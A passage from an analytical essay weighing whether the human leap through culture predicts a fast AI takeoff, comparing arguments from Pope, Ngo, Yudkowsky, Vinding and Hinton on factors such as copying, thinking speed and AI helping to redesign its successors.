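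Pope answered that the resemblance was low for AI research and moderate for new training data, but he thought forecasters should work out cause and effect separately in each case instead of relying on resemblance. For example, more computation helps both brains and AI systems. This predicts that existing trends will continue in AI, but it predicts an explosion in human history because culture suddenly put about nine orders of magnitude more learning to use.

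That figure is hard to reconcile with his essay. Nine orders of magnitude corresponds to all 1.2 billion updates in one brain, before any loss. He assumes that only one part in 10,000 survives, which leaves five orders of magnitude.

Pope added that a model can improve by training on its own checked work only until the checker's scores stop matching the work's real quality. He wrote that "the world would look extremely different" if scientific theories and engineering designs had checkers as simple and reliable as those for chess and proofs.

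### Missing factors and new thresholds

Richard Ngo and Yudkowsky had discussed the same question in 2021. Ngo had once been fairly convinced by the argument that AI would take off because humans had. After looking into the details, he came to think that a sharp cultural shift caused part of the human jump, and that this shift "won't be present when we train AIs". Yudkowsky replied that "other factors will be present in AIs but not in humans". He said that people cannot enlarge brains or join them together, while a developer could plausibly run more and more of an AI. He compared running more of an AI to communication between humans, "but squared".

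Ngo objected that it was then quite difficult to make a neural network better by giving it more computation while it worked. This has since become easier, which favours Yudkowsky's view on this point. Developers now train models to reason at length before answering, and models solve more problems when they have more attempts.

Yudkowsky also cited culture as a reason to expect strange thresholds in the history of AI, because human history contained one that nobody would have guessed from a smooth trend. Ngo answered that people will do whatever AI cannot yet do, which should smooth out its effects. He argued that culture was a sharp threshold for humans because there was no other intelligent species to learn it from, and that humans would have developed more gradually if there had been one.

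Language models are like that imagined learner because they received their culture from a species that already had it. People also filled gaps in the discoveries of 2026, for example by explaining the Unique Games proof. But the smoothing lasts only while AI needs people. If AI does its own part almost instantly, cutting people's share of the work from 10 to 1 per cent raises the maximum speed-up from tenfold to a hundredfold, so closing the last gaps could bring the largest gains.

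### Five factors compared

The human jump had several parts, and each changes differently between evolution, human designers and AI. Much of the disagreement comes from treating them as one.

| Factor | From evolution to human designers | From human designers to AI |
|---|---|---|
| Starting knowledge | Designers can draw on everything people have recorded about any problem | Nearly the same written stock, held more broadly but with less unrecorded know-how |
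| Speed of trials | Designers can reject an idea in minutes instead of waiting a generation | Much faster thinking and simulation, but little change in slow physical tests |
| Number of workers | Far fewer designers than organisms | As many copies as the available chips can run |
| Copying of skills | Learned skills pass on through years of teaching | Exact copies within minutes, though new findings need notes or further training |
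| Redesigning the learner | Selection changed brains slowly, and people have not redesigned them | AI can help to design its successor |

Starting knowledge gave designers an enormous advantage over evolution. Selection also starts with some knowledge, because a genome stores the results of earlier selection. The human genome can hold about 6 billion bits, though Hledík and colleagues think it probably contains far less information. But selection cannot transfer the design of a bird's wing to a fish, whereas an engineer can borrow from any field. Most of this advantage cancels out between designers and AI, as it did in the example with 20 yes-or-no choices.

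Selection tests a whole population at once, and the limit derived by Hledík and colleagues rises in proportion to the population's size. Human designers ran fewer trials at once than evolution did, but they overcame this disadvantage by choosing their trials well. AI could combine well-chosen trials with a very large number of copies working at once, although copies that think alike will often duplicate each other's work.

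Human thinking is also hard to speed up. People read at about 28 to 45 bits a second, according to *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?*, and understand less if they go faster. A developer can run a model on faster hardware, but that doesn't make a bridge under test rust any faster.

Copying may be the largest change. Hinton (2023), in *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence*, points out that a brain's knowledge depends on the peculiarities of its own hardware and dies with it. A younger brain can acquire that knowledge only by learning to imitate the older one, which he calls "a slow and painful process". By contrast, thousands of identical digital models can study different data and pool what they learn by averaging. A model with a trillion 16-bit parameters takes up 16 trillion bits, and a connection that carries 10 billion bits a second can copy it in about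 27 minutes. Dictating the same bits at the speed of speech would take about 13,000 years. This exaggerates the gap in useful knowledge, because if each parameter holds 2 bits of knowledge, dictating that knowledge would take about 1,600 years.

The human jump involved nothing like the ability to redesign the learner, as even Pope notes, so a forecast based on human history alone would leave that ability out.

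The combined effect depends on the kind of work. Suppose each AI worker thinks 20 times as fast as a person, and extra copies multiply useful effort by another 10 after allowing for duplicated work. Research would go 200 times as fast in a branch of mathematics with no experiments, but just under twice as fast in a field where waiting for experiments takes up half the time at human speed.

### What each conclusion predicts

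One conclusion is that inheritance removes the largest factor, so the old ratio does not apply to AI. *Chimps, Humans, and AI* (Vinding, 2020) makes a version of this argument, saying that humans went from having no symbolic language and no cumulative technology to having both, and that a step from nothing to something can happen only once. An AI can know more physics than people do, but it cannot repeat the step from no physics to some. Vinding adds that the human step came largely from cultural change over thousands of years, not from a sudden improvement in individual brains.

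Vinding uses chess to question the common picture in which all humans are bunched together far below what a machine could reach. On the Elo rating scale, an early beginner scores about 300 and the best human ever reached 2,882, while estimates for perfect play are around 3,600. The gap above the best human is much smaller than the range below. But by Vinding's own figure, even that smaller gap would leave the best human with a winning percentage of about 1.5 against perfect play. Chess may also have a lower ceiling than engineering.

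If this conclusion is right, AI should quickly reach the frontier of human knowledge in well-documented fields, then move beyond it at a pace that depends on computing power, ways to check results, and experiments. Progress should stay uneven between mathematics and medicine. Vinding considers a sudden takeoff by a single AI system unlikely and expects studies of economic growth to be a better guide to the future than the comparison with chimpanzees.

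The other conclusion is that AI starts at the frontier of every field and also gains from all the remaining factors together. No human designer began with a working knowledge of chemistry, statistics, law and metallurgy, or could pass it all to a million colleagues in an afternoon. The knowledge AI shares with people gives it no lead over humanity as a whole, but it lets every copy start useful work immediately. On this view, AI needs no new cultural revolution, because faster thinking, copying and redesign could reinforce each other.

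On this view, AI should find many results that depend on combining distant specialties, and should speed up its own improvement by contributing to AI research. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* predicts that AI will begin recursive self-improvement within two to ten years, and that the resulting models will make today's arguments about AI's limits irrelevant. Experiments would slow AI researchers less than they slow human ones, because better researchers would need fewer experiments and could design faster equipment.

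The two conclusions are partly compatible, because AI could become hundreds of times faster than people even if the history of evolution was no reason to expect it. They differ most over what happens once AI does nearly all the research. If the gains come mainly from a one-time increase in effort, progress should slow when developers stop adding chips. But progress should keep accelerating without more chips if redesign and better research methods keep reinforcing each other, and it should spread to fields where experiments now limit the speed of progress.
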